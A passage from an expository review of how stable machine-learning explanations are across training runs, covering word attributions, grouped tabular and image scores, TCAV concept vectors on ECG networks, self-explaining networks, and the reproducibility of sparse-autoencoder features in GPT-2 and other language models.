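A speaker's voice is present in every word. If the method silences one word, the model can still recognise the voice from the others, so every word gets a low score and the ranking is again mostly noise. A band of frequencies throughout the recording might be a better group for these tasks. Shen and colleagues propose explaining speech in terms of frequency and also mention loudness and pitch, which the standard methods cannot score directly.

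### Words in written text

Word-level explanations also vary between runs. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the French language model CamemBERT with 100 different seeds to tell news from opinion. All 100 models agreed on the class of eight of the ten short excerpts tested. The researchers explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which always returns the same scores for the same network, so any variation came from training. They also asked 42 people to highlight the words behind their own decisions.

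Over all words, the correlation between one run and the average of the others was about 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. The correlation between two single runs is lower, roughly the square of these numbers, or about 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion.

Agreement between runs was much lower for the top word alone than for the full map of word scores. People's agreement also fell, but by less. A user who sees the full map therefore gets a more repeatable explanation than one who sees only the top word. Even the agreement on full maps may have causes unrelated to meaning, since the models gave high scores to the first and last tokens of sentences in at least one excerpt.

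People tended to highlight whole passages, while the models' scores varied sharply from word to word. Words may therefore be too small a unit for this task. In one excerpt, both people and models singled out *raison*, part of the phrase *avoir raison* ("to be right"). Training runs could divide credit differently among the words of such a phrase, as they do among neighbouring pixels.

Bogaert and colleagues sorted the words' scores into four levels of importance instead of grouping the words. This raised agreement on the top word but lowered agreement over all words. They warn that many tied scores can raise a correlation without making the explanations more similar.

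### Correlated columns in a table

In *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score a block of correlated columns by how consistently it moves in the same direction as the model's predictions. Their method, BlockCIR, does not add up attributions or remove anything.

The method first centres each column by subtracting the midpoint between its lower and upper quartiles, and does the same for the predictions. For row i and column j, it then multiplies the centred value by the centred prediction to get pᵢⱼ. This product is positive if both are high or both are low. The score of a block G is

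BlockCIR(G) = ½ × (1 + Σ pᵢⱼ / Σ |pᵢⱼ|),

where both sums run over all rows and all columns in the block. The score is 1 if the columns and the prediction always move together, 0 if they always move in opposite directions, and 0.5 if the two tendencies balance.

Adding an exact copy of the only column in a block doubles both sums and leaves the score unchanged, so the block does not get credit twice. But if one column rises as the prediction rises and another falls equally strongly, the block scores 0.5, the same as a block with no relation to the prediction. The score can also miss nonlinear relationships, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge.

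The BlockCIR experiments tested whether a fraction of the rows would give the same ranking as the full data. They all used the same seed, so they do not measure agreement between training runs. That agreement would be high almost by definition, because BlockCIR uses only the inputs and the predictions. Two runs that make the same predictions get the same scores, whichever inputs they rely on. The models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) would both get equal scores for x₁ and x₂, although each model ignores one of them. Such scores could be useful for studying the data, but a hospital could not use them to find out which measurements its own network uses.

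### How grouping goes wrong

A group can combine part of the pattern that a model uses with unrelated inputs. If a superpixel covers half of the cloudy patch and an equal area of healthy lung, its average score understates the patch's importance. Positive and negative scores on the two sides of an edge can also cancel within a group. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, warn that aggregating over space or time and losing the sign of the scores can distort the apparent size or direction of an effect. Every run may have the same distortion, so agreement between runs would not reveal it.

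*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* finds that explanations of FogNet, a three-dimensional convolutional network that forecasts coastal fog, depend heavily on how the researcher groups the grid cells. According to Krell and colleagues, explanations at different scales could describe FogNet's behaviour in completely opposite ways. In a convolutional network, a single cell carries little information on its own, so removing one may have little effect even if the network relies on the pattern around it.

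The FogNet study therefore recommends comparing several groupings instead of trusting one. Explanations computed with different groupings measure different things about the model, and the places where they differ can show the scale of the patterns it has learned. Achara and colleagues similarly advise reporting results for both coarse and fine regions.

Groups can also be too large to be informative. In the extreme case, the whole film is one group, and its score is the difference between the prediction for the film and the prediction for a blank image. Any two runs that make the same two predictions agree perfectly on this score, but it doesn't show where in the film the evidence is. A group that covers the entire right lung is less extreme, but its score still can't separate the cloudy patch from a chest tube in the same lung. Scores for larger groups therefore agree more across runs partly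 because they are less detailed.

Removing a large group may also make runs disagree even if they agree on every real film, for example when a blank rectangle covers a lung. Comparing the runs' predictions on the masked films can show whether this happens. The color of the replacement matters too. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black patch may suggest air around the lung instead of just hiding the lung. Filling the region with plausible content avoids this, but if the rest of the film makes a cloudy patch easy to guess, the replacement will be cloudy too, and the region will score close to zero even if the network relies on it.

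## Explaining with named features and concepts

Some models take named features as inputs. A breast-cancer model may take the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, so researchers can score the same meaningful units in every training run. CheXNet takes only pixels, so a researcher has to locate a concept such as pleural effusion inside the network again after each retraining.

### Models whose inputs already have names

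Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, trained simple models 1,000 times on the same data and looked for groups of runs with similar explanations. One data set describes 569 breast tumours by 30 measurements. The other, COMPAS, covers about 7,200 US defendants and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. Each run's explanation was the average absolute SHAP value of every feature. A clustering program sorted the runs into groups, accepting more than one group only if the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups, reached 0.25.

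On both data sets, logistic regression produced two groups in each of ten train-test splits. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, and the groups were about equally accurate. Random forests also formed two groups on the breast-cancer data, with some overlap.

Neither result shows the effect of the seed alone. The random forests differed in settings such as tree depth as well as in their seeds. The solver for logistic regression is deterministic, so Bensmail varied the penalty on large weights instead of the seed. With the penalty fixed, all 1,000 logistic regressions fell into a single group because the solver returns the same model every time. When the penalty varied, two groups also appeared on artificial data with uncorrelated features, so redundant inputs are not the only reason explanations change.

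The number of groups is doubtful too. The method subtracts the average explanation from each run's explanation and rescales the difference to a length of 1, which discards its size. If retraining only moves a little importance between perimeter and area, by an amount that varies smoothly across runs, then after rescaling, all runs that give perimeter slightly more importance than average become one point and all the others become the opposite point. The clustering program would find two perfect groups even though the variation was small and continuous. Bensmail describes the logistic regressions as lying along a smooth arc, which is consistent with continuous variation.

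Each group contains runs from the whole range of penalties, so Bensmail argues that the groups do not simply separate weak penalties from strong ones. This is hard to reconcile with a deterministic solver. On fixed data, nearly equal penalties give nearly equal models, so two well-separated groups should have different penalties.

The models also differed in their predictions. In one split of the breast-cancer data, Bensmail compared a typical model from each group on the 171 test tumours. Their predicted probabilities of cancer differed by more than 0.3 for 15 tumours. For one malignant tumour, the probabilities were 0.72 and 0.04. Some of the difference in explanations may therefore come from inputs that a filter for equal predictions would have removed.

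Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, isolated the effect of the seed by training five recurrent networks that differed only in their seeds for each of four large open online courses. The networks predicted whether students would pass the course from features such as their weekly time in videos. Average accuracy, weighted equally between students who passed and those who failed, was between 93% and 98%. The explanation method searched for the smallest change in a student's features that would reverse the prediction, and gave each feature a score from 0 to 1.

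In a course on signal processing, time spent on videos in week 10 scored 0.34 in one network, among its highest scores, and 0.00 in another. The share of a video that students replayed was important in only two of the five networks. Rerunning the explanation method on one network with new seeds changed the scores much less than switching networks did. But with LIME and SHAP, the explainer's seed also caused a lot of variation.

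These features have clear meanings, but several dozen of them over ten weeks give hundreds of scores, and the features are not independent. The most important ones included total time in videos, the number of video clicks and the number of times a student loaded a video, which overlap. The networks may have divided credit among them arbitrarily, as in the example with two equal inputs. Swamy did not explain any model in terms of raw clicks, so the results do not show whether engineered features are more stable than raw data.

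Swamy also tried adversarial training, which adds slightly altered examples designed to mislead the network. In the signal-processing course, this cut the share of features with a noticeable score from 18% to 5%, and the scores varied less between runs. Part of the drop in variation may be automatic, because scores that are zero in every run do not vary. The benefit did not extend to LIME and SHAP, whose explanations became more variable in one small course.

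In Swamy's interviews with 15 learning scientists, the participants readily accepted that two teaching assistants might give different reasons for thinking that a student was struggling, but they trusted two equally accurate models less when the models gave the same conflicting reasons.

### How concept vectors and TCAV scores work

For networks that take raw data, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept vectors and a method called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a researcher takes five steps:

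1. Collect pictures of striped things, perhaps 30 of them, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.
4. For each photograph x of a zebra, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move towards "striped".
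5. Count the zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. Their share of all the zebra photographs is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has only two units, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for three photographs are (2, −1), (1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5). The sensitivities are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.7. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3.

A random set of pictures also produces a vector with a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many sets of random pictures, typically 500, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. A score well above 0.5 means that moving towards the concept usually raises the class score, and one well below 0.5 means that it usually lowers it.

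A TCAV score is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity to a concept, regardless of size, so it can exaggerate a small change between runs. If every zebra photograph has a sensitivity to stripes of 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in the next, the score drops from 1 to 0, although stripes barely affect either network's output. Late layers can make this worse, because if only averaging and one linear step follow the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, and any single concept vector scores either 0 or 1.

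Concept vectors from two training runs cannot be compared number by number, because the seventh unit of one network need not correspond to the seventh unit of the other. The researcher has to fit a new vector for the same concept in each network, using the same example pictures, and then compare the sensitivities or TCAV scores.

### Three heart-rhythm concepts in five networks

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested whether TCAV results survive retraining. They trained a small convolutional network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 day-long ECG recordings. The original network reached an AUC of 0.976 on patients it had not seen. They then trained four more copies with new seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data.

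They tested three concepts from the data set's annotations: irregular timing between heartbeats, ectopic (abnormal) beats, and distance in time from a change of rhythm. For each concept, they fitted vectors at three depths in the network. In each test, they used 200 random samples of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, and compared the TCAV scores with those of vectors fitted to random labels.

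Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a vector for irregular timing might simply point towards the diagnosis. To prevent this, Jennah and colleagues refitted every vector using only windows without atrial fibrillation. In the original network, this changed three of the nine results: one reversed direction, one lost significance and one gained it.

The table shows how many of the five networks had a significant positive or negative association after this control, along with Jennah and colleagues' classification. The remaining networks had no significant association.

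| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 5 positive (replicates) | 2 positive, 2 negative (reversal) | 3 positive (inconclusive) |
| Ectopic beats | 5 positive (replicates) | 3 positive, 2 negative (reversal) | 4 positive (inconclusive) |
| Distance to rhythm change | 2 positive, 3 negative (reversal) | 4 negative (replicates) | 2 positive, 2 negative (reversal) |

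Two of the nine combinations replicated, four reversed and three were inconclusive, under the study's rule that a result replicates only if it is significant in all five networks. The study counted distance to rhythm change in the middle layer as a third replication, but that result was not significant in the original network, so it should count as inconclusive.

The rule also makes reversals easier to find, because one significant result in the opposite direction to the original network's is enough for a reversal, while replication requires all five networks to agree. Still, none of the four reversals here depends on a single unusual run, since each has at least two significant results in each direction. Two of them do depend on the choice of reference. Irregular timing in the middle layer and distance to rhythm change in the final layer would be inconclusive if the reference were the one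 network without a significant result. With the original reference, requiring two opposing networks instead of one would leave all four reversals in place. Requiring three would leave two, although Jennah and colleagues count only one.

A strong result in one network was little guarantee that other networks would agree. Distance to rhythm change had a significantly negative score in the final layer of the original network, both before and after the control, but a significantly positive one in two of the other four networks. Because the 200 samples all come from the same network, they reduce the noise in that network's score and can make even a small effect significant, but they contain no information about what another seed would produce.

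Both clear replications were in the early layer, whereas Grad-CAM's maps of photographs were most stable in the top layer. Two results are too few to establish a pattern. If the direction in each network were a coin toss, all five would agree one time in 16, so one agreement among nine combinations would not be surprising.

The study covers one architecture, one data set and five seeds, and Jennah and colleagues do not present their count as a general rate of reversal. They report the direction and significance of effects in the retrained networks but not their sizes, so some reversals may be small shifts around 0.5. The results also do not show that concepts are less stable than raw inputs, because Jennah and colleagues did not compare Grad-CAM or SHAP attributions between seeds. They computed those attributions only to see whether their size rose and fell with the amount of irregular timing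 or the number of ectopic beats.

### Choices that a concept explanation adds

A pixel-level explanation needs a network, an image and a method. A concept explanation also needs examples of the concept, random counterexamples and a layer. Changing any of these three can change the result, even when the network stays the same.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one fixed scene classifier using two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one vector on each set. The vectors classified their concepts accurately, with an average AUC of about 0.9, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. Two random directions in a 512-unit layer typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so these pairs were only slightly more similar than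 chance.

Two nearly unrelated directions can both detect a concept because activations are redundant, much like neighbouring pixels. The photographs influence which direction the classifier finds. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. A similar problem would arise with chest X-rays if most of the films with effusion came from intensive care, because the vector might then point partly towards tubes and wires.

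Other kinds of concept explanation also changed with the collection of examples. One method labels each neuron with the concept that most strongly activates it, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels with ADE20k and Pascal. One neuron was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Another method explained the prediction "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing examples that resemble the network's training data.

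Concept vectors also depend on which random counterexamples are used. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples cut the variance to a tenth. Experiments with images, text, tables and combined image-text models agreed with this.

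TCAV scores often do not stabilize in the same way. Their variance fell at first, but in most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments it then levelled off, however many examples they added. They attribute this to inputs whose true sensitivity is zero or close to it. When it is exactly zero, the estimate is positive or negative by chance, no matter how small the error is. If 20% of the zebra photographs are like this and their estimates tend to switch sign together, the TCAV score could jump between 0.6 and 0.8 even with an almost perfect concept vector.

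The best use of a fixed number of random examples therefore depends on the goal. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using them all at once to get a stable vector. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the examples into several sets, computing a score for each and averaging the scores. With s sets, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/s. This averaging does not reduce differences between training runs.

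The direction of an effect can even depend on the layer. In the original ECG network, irregular timing had a positive association with atrial fibrillation in the early layer and a negative one in the middle layer, with or without the control. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite Nicolson and colleagues, who found that concept vectors are inconsistent across layers, mix related concepts and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. If a researcher tries several layers and reports the most convincing one, the result can easily fail to generalise.

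A comparison between training runs can use the same concept examples, random examples and layer in every network, so that any remaining disagreement comes from the networks. Any agreement, however, applies only to those examples and that layer. Five networks might all link effusion to pneumonia when the examples come from one hospital, but not when they come from another.

### Building the concepts into the model

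A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then uses them to predict the answer. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as f(g(x)), where g turns an image into concept values and f turns those values into a class. Training minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). The first term penalises wrong classes, the second penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

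The concept labels should make the first step fairly stable. If two runs are each right about the presence of effusion on 90% of films, they can disagree on at most 20%. The labels don't determine which concepts the second step relies on, so collinearity causes the same problem here as it does with raw inputs. If effusion and an enlarged heart usually appear together, one run can base its prediction on effusion and another on heart size, with little difference in accuracy.

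Feng and colleagues looked for such alternatives by training several models at once on top of a shared, frozen network, with an added reward for producing different concept values for the same image. The resulting models relied on different concepts without losing accuracy. For example, one model might identify a bird by its wing pattern and another by its beak. This shows that the data permit different explanations, but ordinary retraining may rarely produce them. Feng and colleagues write that changing only the seed often produces models with similar internal representations. That would help stability, but similar representations do not guarantee that the second step gives each concept the same weight.

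A concept's value can also contain information that its name doesn't describe. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes models that had only one concept and learned to predict the concept and the answer together. The concept's value appeared to contain useful information about the answer beyond whether the concept was present. Two runs could therefore give "effusion" the same importance even though its value encodes different information in each.

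Another proposal is to give every training run the same list of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a training recipe that fixes the concept library, the baseline that represents a concept's absence, and the rule that contributions add up to the output. Runs still end up with different parameters, but their explanations have the same format, so a user can compare them concept by concept. The scores can still disagree. The five ECG networks also shared their concepts, but they disagreed about the direction of the effect in four of nine cases.

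## Explaining with features learned from data

People chose the concepts for the five ECG networks. When a network instead learns its explanatory features from data, a new training run can change both the features and their scores.

### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who introduced the self-explaining neural network (SENN), made an early claim that explanations in raw inputs are less robust than explanations in higher-level features. SENN uses their formula f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x), where one network computes the units h and another computes the weights θ. For images, they trained h as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, with a penalty that keeps most units close to zero. They represent each unit by the training images that activate it most. In a digit classifier, one unit seemed to respond to diagonal strokes like the one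 in a 7.

The weights depend on the input, so they could differ wildly between two similar images. A regulariser, an extra penalty during training, discourages this:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖.

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, and J(x) contains the derivatives of the units with respect to the input. If the weights were constant, the two terms would be equal and the penalty would be zero. When the weights vary, the product rule shows that the terms differ by Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x), the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the weights. Training minimises the sum of the classification error, λL_θ and the autoencoder's penalty, so a larger λ gives steadier weights.

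To compare SENN with LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input x for the input x′ that maximises

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

A lower maximum means a more stable explanation. For the other methods, attributions replace θ and raw inputs replace h. SENN's maximum was consistently much lower than theirs.

With learned units, however, SENN's ratio divides the change in the explanation by the change in the units, while the raw-input method's ratio divides it by the change in the image. If a small change moves the image by 0.1 and the units by 1, and changes both explanations by 1, the ratio is 1 for SENN and 10 for the raw-input method. SENN's ratio also depends on the arbitrary scale of the units. Multiplying every unit by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 makes the ratio 100 times smaller without changing any of the contributions θᵢhᵢ.

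On the tabular data, which included COMPAS, the scores for SENN and the other methods divide by the same distance because h(x) = x. SENN's units are then the raw inputs, so its advantage must come from the model's design and the regulariser rather than from a higher level of explanation. Part of the gap may be noise in the explainers, since LIME and SHAP used only 100 random samples per explanation. None of these tests involved retraining.

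Even against input changes, the regulariser stabilises only the weights. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* that small changes to an image can alter the learned units, and therefore the explanation, without changing the prediction.

Four graduate students, Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues, later rebuilt SENN from scratch. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, they report that accuracy fell considerably more with stronger regularisation than the original paper had found. They had trouble finding any example whose explanation made sense, and concluded that good explanations were not reproducible. They did come close to the original accuracy, reaching 98.9% on handwritten digits and 80.9% on COMPAS, compared with 99% and 82%. Both data sets are easy tests for a new kind of model, however. *Q-SENN* (2023), which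 proposes a successor, describes the original as lacking accuracy and unsuited to complex data beyond handwritten digits.

### Matching the features of two autoencoders

Researchers have studied the effect of the seed much more closely for sparse autoencoders, which explain a network that already exists. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector a of the network's activations and computes

z = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc) and â = W_dec·z + b_dec.

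The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. In the TopK version, it keeps only the k largest entries. Each nonzero entry is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. The reconstruction â is the sum of the constant b_dec and a few of these directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises ‖a − â‖², sometimes with an added penalty on z.

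Researchers usually count a feature as shared by two autoencoders if the cosine similarity between its directions in the two is at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) matches each feature to the most similar one in the other autoencoder and allows several features to share a match. *PhysSAE* (2026) instead pairs features one to one to maximize total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods and found little difference, with an intersection-over-union of 0.978 between the two sets of matched features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also defines a stricter criterion that requires the encoder weights to match as well. Percentages of shared features from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

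A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and in hundreds of dimensions unrelated directions almost never come that close. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys its correspondence with the other. No pair then reached 0.7, so chance agreement is close to zero. They also checked whether matched features respond to the same tokens (words or pieces of words). For features that reappeared in every run, the activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of the best match, and at most 0.03 with those of the second-best match.

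All of these studies retrain only the autoencoder and keep the network it explains fixed. They therefore measure a form of explainer noise, which could be large or small regardless of what happens when the network itself is retrained. As with concept vectors, directions from separately trained networks can't be compared directly, so a researcher who retrained the network would have to match features by the inputs that activate them.

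Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, matched features in this way between two embedding models, which are networks that turn a text into a vector. They trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron models. About 11,000 features, or 8%, had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7. Two training runs of the same architecture would presumably agree more than two models from different companies, but the experiment did not measure how much more.

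### Ninety-six autoencoders for one network

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the activations of one layer of GPT-2, a small language model. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 were active for any one token. All the runs used the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. For each feature of one autoencoder, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. On average, about 75% of them did, so two of these autoencoders typically share about three quarters of their features.

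Few features had a rate near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. In this comparison, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. In a second comparison with the same settings, 45% were stable and 8% were unstable.

A language model wrote a short description of each feature based on texts that activated it. Unstable features often responded to surface patterns, such as words beginning with "Tor", while stable features more often responded to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions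 of 100 features, half of them stable, GPT-5 correctly identified whether the feature was stable in 88 cases.

To test how much the features matter, the researchers deleted some from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate. Deleting the unstable features still had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's next-token predictions, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage.

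These frequencies also suggest that the explanation of a single prediction is more reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. Of the 64 features active on an average token, about 38 would be stable and about three unstable, with the rest in between. The deletion experiment measured average effects, so an unstable feature can still matter for a particular prediction.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Many of the resulting features still had descriptions that accurately predicted when they would be active, but few features reappeared with other seeds. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is reproducible, or that the network has learned anything.

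### Different axes for the same plane

A feature found in one training run may be missing from another because it was noise, or because the other run represented the same activations with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues call the second possibility *basis ambiguity*.

Suppose that some of a network's activations lie in a plane. One autoencoder describes the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses the perpendicular pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first reconstructs the point (1, 3) as 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1). The second reconstructs it as 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6). Both reconstructions are exact and use two features. But (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of at most 0.6 with the second autoencoder's features, so it counts as missing there.

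The attributions differ too. If the network's output is twice the first coordinate plus the second, it equals 5 at this point. The first autoencoder's features contribute 2 and 3 to the output, and the second autoencoder's contribute 6 and −1. As with redundant inputs, different runs can split the same total differently.

The mismatch can be worse in more dimensions. In four dimensions, an autoencoder can learn four perpendicular directions whose entries are all ½ or −½. None has a cosine above 0.5 with any original axis, so none would count as a match, even though both dictionaries span the whole space.

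Sparsity normally limits this freedom. If most activations lay on one of the two axes of the plane, only the first dictionary could describe each of them with a single feature, so training would favour it. The ambiguity is harder to resolve when many features share few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the directions that different runs learned for them covered similar subspaces.

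GPT-2's unstable features show some of the same signs. They effectively occupy 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. The main directions of this subspace in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs well. This overlap is informative mainly for the few strongest directions, because even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features by their directions provides better evidence. It worked almost as well on a different run, so unstable features must point into similar regions of the space each time.

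Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that basis ambiguity causes every unstable feature, and one result from Lim and colleagues is hard to explain that way. Lim and colleagues measured how crowded a feature's surroundings are by its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because a run would have more freedom to rotate them. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts for which every run learns features, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights.

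Crowding is also useful because a researcher can measure it in a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a researcher can use crowding to identify the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% using activation frequency. A classifier that combines these two measurements with four others reaches 87%. The classifier worked almost as well on larger models of the same family, but needed rescaling before it worked on GPT-2.

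### Why estimates of agreement differ

The average of 75% for GPT-2 is much higher than the widely cited 30% from an earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, and measured the share of features that different seeds had in common. They concluded that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

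Dictionary size may explain some of the difference. Peng and colleagues retrained autoencoders of three sizes on the Gemini embedding model, with one alternate seed per size, and matched the features one to one.

| Features in the dictionary | Active features per text | Matched features | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

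As the dictionary grows, the share of matched features falls but their number rises. A researcher who wants as many reproducible features as possible could still prefer the largest dictionary, if they can tell which ones are reproducible. Each size had only one extra seed, so the results don't show how much these shares vary between pairs of runs. The largest dictionary also had 64 active features instead of 32, which tends to lower agreement. On GPT-2, the same change reduced the share of stable features from 62% to 52%, so it could account for some of the drop from 87.0% to 54.5%, though probably not most of it.

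A theory by Peng and colleagues predicts this pattern. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. Let pᵢ be the frequency of atomic feature i, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all atomic features except the m most common. They prove that if a dictionary with m features has the right sparsity and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it recovers every atomic feature for which pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), where C is a constant. Two runs that meet these conditions must therefore share the most common features but may differ in the rarer ones.

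If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features that the theorem guarantees grows only with √m, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks as the dictionary grows. The bound is pessimistic, and in simulations autoencoders recovered many more features than it guarantees.

Other experiments support the idea of a common core. About 73% of the features in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, and the figure was the same for the alternate seed. More common features were more likely to have these matches. Even autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Those directions matched at most 15% of the time.

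The effect of dictionary size on feature stability varies across models and layers. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the stable share fell from 68% to 51% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B, but rose from 34% to 39% in an early layer of GPT-2. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. Later layers are often, but not always, a better source of reproducible features. GPT-2's unstable share fell from 22% in layer 4 to 3% in layer 10, and Gemma-2's also fell with depth, but some Pythia results did not follow this trend.

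Training runs can learn almost entirely different features when too many features are active at once. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, whose activation vectors have 512 entries. They trained three for each of three values of k, the number of features active at once. After a billion tokens, 64% of the features reappeared in both other runs at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. An autoencoder that uses 256 features to describe 512 numbers is hardly sparse, so training barely favors one set of directions over another. Most features at k = 256 were rarely or never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

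Short training runs also lower agreement, but more training helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens. Real agreement may be lower than the GPT-2 and Pythia figures, because both groups kept the order of the data fixed. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes features easier to match.

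### Making learned features more stable

The simplest remedy is to choose another type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The table shows how much of the activation variance each one reconstructs.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
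| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version penalises the sum of the activations. It is the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but reconstructs the activations less well. HierarchicalTopK is also trained to reconstruct them well with fewer active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80, but has only a third as many unstable features. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't always reduce stability, although here it requires slightly more active features, which makes each explanation longer.

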